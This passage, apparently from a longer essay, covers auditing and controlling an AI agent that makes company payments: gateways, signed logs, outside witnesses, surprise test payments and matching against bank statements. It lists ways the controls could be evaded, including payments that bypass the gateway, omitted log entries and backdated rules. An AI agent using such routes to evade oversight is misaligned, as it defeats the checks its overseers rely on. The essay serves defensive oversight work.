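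These limits work only if every payment goes through the gateway. If a thief steals the gateway's bank credentials, the caps do not apply and the thief can take whatever is in the account. The company can reduce this risk by asking the bank to refuse instructions from any machine except the gateway, and by keeping only enough money in the account for that day's payments.

### A claim that an auditor can test

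The company wants to tell its clients that every payment passed a stated version of its rules before going out. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be audited only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how those records will determine whether the claim is true. The company might therefore claim that every payment from one account in November passed version 12 of its rules before going out.

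The auditor works from the gateway's signed decisions, the dated rules and payee lists, and the bank's statement. A single payment without an earlier approval contradicts the claim. She can support the claim only if she matches every payment to an approval that followed the rules. If the bank's records for one day are missing and she has found no violation elsewhere, she should call the claim undecidable and name the missing records.

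The claim can be true even when prevention has failed, because a fraudster who fools the team that maintains the payee list can get a false payment past every rule. The claim can also be false when nobody has lost anything, for example if an employee pays a genuine electricity bill through the bank's website. Clients therefore have to read the rules to decide how much a report that the company followed them should reassure them.

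The company itself is now part of the threat model. It might omit embarrassing entries from the log, choose an unusually clean sample for the auditor or backdate its rules. Suppose a $30,000 payment gets through on 14 November because someone raised a client's cap without approval. The company could then write a version of the rules with the higher cap and date it 1 November.

To prevent this, the gateway sends a hash of each version of the rules and payee list to an outside witness before using that version. Every signed decision names the versions that applied. Each entry also needs enough detail for the auditor to check the decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough to reconstruct it. If the entries include the client, payee account, amount, invoice number, time and any approvals, the auditor can rerun the rules on every decision and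 compare the results.

She also attempts test payments of her own choosing. With a client's help, she submits an invoice from an unlisted supplier, one over the cap and one that the company has already paid. She also tries to send the bank a payment instruction from the agent's machine without using the gateway. The invoices should look ordinary and arrive without warning, because a gateway that could recognise the tests could treat them differently. Afterwards she checks that the log contains all her attempts, since a missing one would be good evidence that the log omits other attempts too.

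### Payments that have no log entry

Suppose that 200 of November's 200,000 payments bypassed the gateway. The company's log contains the other 199,800, and all of them are in order. The chance that the auditor finds at least one of the 200 depends mainly on which list she uses:

| List the auditor examines | 25 random payments | 3,000 random payments | Every payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
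| The bank's statement | 2.5% | 95% | 100% |

The percentages for the bank's statement come from the same formula as those for a SOC 2 sample. Sampling the log can't reveal a payment that is missing from it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, requires an auditor looking for omitted items to select from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, she might start from shipping documents.

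If the company had hidden only one payment, checking even 3,000 from the bank's statement would give her just a 1.5% chance of finding it, and that payment might be the largest of the month. A computer can match all 200,000, so she has little reason to sample here. She can save sampling for work that takes human judgement, such as deciding whether staff called a supplier before changing its account number.

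Matching works best if the gateway gives each payment a unique ID and the bank's statement shows it. She should check every payment on the statement against the approvals in the log, and every approval against the statement. A payment with no approval contradicts the claim, but an approval with no payment may only mean that the bank rejected the instruction or will carry it out next month.

Only the agent should use the payment account. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth. If employees used the payment account for other bills, the auditor couldn't tell who made any payment missing from the agent's log.

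The auditor should get the statement directly from the bank, using contact details she has found independently. According to PCAOB's *AS 2310*, an auditor who asks a third party to confirm something should choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply herself. Even this may not be enough if the company supplies the address. The auditor of the brokerage Peregrine Financial Group let Peregrine's staff say where to send a request to confirm its bank balance. The address was a post office box that the owner, Russell Wasendorf, secretly controlled, and he returned the form with a forged signature. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that Peregrine's 2011 accounts overstated its funds by more than $215 million.

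A genuine statement covers only one account, so the company could pay some invoices from an account at another bank that the auditor doesn't know about. Clients can help expose this by sending her a list of the invoices their suppliers say the company has paid. If an invoice on the list has no matching payment on the statement, the company may have paid it from a hidden account.

Many agents have no equivalent of a bank statement. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests a method for estimating how many actions are missing from several incomplete logs, based on how much the logs overlap. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. With only two logs from inside the system, the estimated range contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The method needed a record of the end result, such as which files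 had changed, to count the missing actions.

### Owners, threats and response times

The table sets out who could run each part of the design.

| Job | Design | Owner | Threat | Response time | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Approved payee list | Supplier-records team | Deceptive invoice | Before payment | A real supplier says nobody has paid it |
| Prevention | Caps and duplicate checks | Payments manager | Model error or stolen agent credential | Before payment, and within three days for anything that gets through | A client reports a payment it doesn't recognise |
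| Prevention | Bank credentials kept in the gateway | Security engineers | Stolen bank credential | Immediate refusal by the bank | The bank carries out an instruction from another machine |
| Assurance | Signed decisions and dated rules | Gateway engineers, with an outside witness | Edited entries or backdated rules | Within a minute | A decision names rules that the witness never received |
| Assurance | Test payments | Auditor | Rules that exist only on paper | Every month, without warning | A forbidden test payment goes through |
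| Assurance | Matching against the bank's statement | Auditor, with records from the bank | Omitted entries or a chosen sample | Within a month | A payment has no earlier approval |

The company has to stop a harmful payment before the money leaves, because it may not get the money back. The auditor can take several weeks over her report, because clients mostly use it to decide whether to stay with the company.

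Suppliers or clients also tend to notice failures of prevention eventually, because they are missing money, but a failure of assurance may produce no sign, because a false clean report looks exactly like a true one. Clients can test the auditor by arranging with the bank to make a $1 payment outside the gateway, without telling her or the company. If she doesn't report it, her matching doesn't work. Her report can list the payment separately so that it doesn't count against the company.

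### What the two jobs can share

The company needs only one gateway, one set of payment IDs and one log. Its engineers can use the signed decisions to investigate mistakes, and the auditor can use them to check the rules. Her test payments may also reveal faults that the engineers can fix.

The finance team should match the bank's statement against the log every morning, using the auditor's method. This would reveal a stolen bank credential within a day or so instead of a month. The auditor should still run her own match on records she gets from the bank, because the finance team might repeat the same errors every day or leave out something awkward. The engineers, the finance team and an internal auditor would roughly correspond to the three lines model, and the outside auditor would be added to it.

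The key that authorises payments at the bank should not also sign the log, because someone who stole it could make a payment and forge an approval to match. The company should keep the log's key in separate hardware, under different staff. The witness signs its receipts with its own key, which nobody at the company can use. The auditor needs to read the bank's records, but she should not hold any key that can move money, because a thief could steal that too.

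The company also should not choose the auditor's sample or test payments, or learn about them early. The auditor should select a month's items only after the witness has received the hashes for that month's log. If she chose first, the company could alter those entries before sending the hashes.

### Whether payments should stop when logging fails

If the log's database crashes, the gateway can either fail closed, refusing all payments until the database recovers, or fail open, making payments anyway and recording the gap later.

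American government guidance allows for both. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a federal rule requiring organisations to alert the right people when logging fails and to decide in advance what else to do. myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* calls for full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced service unless there is another way to keep the log, but adds that some failures may not justify stopping an organisation's main work. The configuration rules in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* make application servers shut down by default unless availability is "an overriding concern".

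This company should stop payments when the log fails. A four-hour failure would delay about 1,100 payments on average, and most invoices can wait that long. If payments continued, anyone who wanted to hide one could crash the log first. An attacker could still crash it to delay payments, but that would usually do less harm than a hidden theft. The company can keep a backup log on another machine for urgent payments, such as a tax bill due that day.

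In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that saves each decision about an agent's action before announcing it. If the service can't save a decision, it doesn't announce one. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage, every decision the service announced was in its records. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes erased seven announced decisions, yet every hash chain still passed its checks.

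The extra step is fast enough for this company. On one laptop, the service typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer. At that rate, it would process a month's payments in under an hour. The faults in Shaw's tests were accidental, so the tests do not show how well the service would withstand a dishonest operator.

Saving decisions first also leaves some approvals for actions that never happened. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision. If the gateway crashes after saving an approval, it should check with the bank whether a payment with that ID has gone through before trying again. Otherwise it may pay the supplier twice.

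Other failures need less drastic responses. If the witness is unreachable, the gateway can continue for an hour and send the hashes late, but the company could alter entries during that hour. If the bank's statement is late, the auditor can wait.

### When a small firm can combine roles

A bakery that makes 300 payments a month doesn't need a different person in charge of each of the six controls. If it pays only its own bills, the person who bears the losses also runs the business, so there may be nobody outside to convince. The owner could use the bank's payee list and daily limit instead of a gateway, and check all 300 payments against the statement in an afternoon.

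Even there, the person or agent who adds payees should not also be able to release payments alone. Many banks let a business require a second person's approval, which may be enough. Combining the other roles is reasonable if the firm could survive the largest possible loss and someone who can't make payments sees the bank's records.

A small firm that holds other people's money needs more separation of duties. The CFTC found that Wasendorf had exclusive control over Peregrine's customer account and its financial reporting. In a related complaint, the CFTC (2013) said he defrauded more than 24,000 customers over two decades. One engineer at a small payment firm could reasonably run both the gateway and its log, but an outside accountant should get the statement straight from the bank and match every payment. This would take little time at a firm that size.
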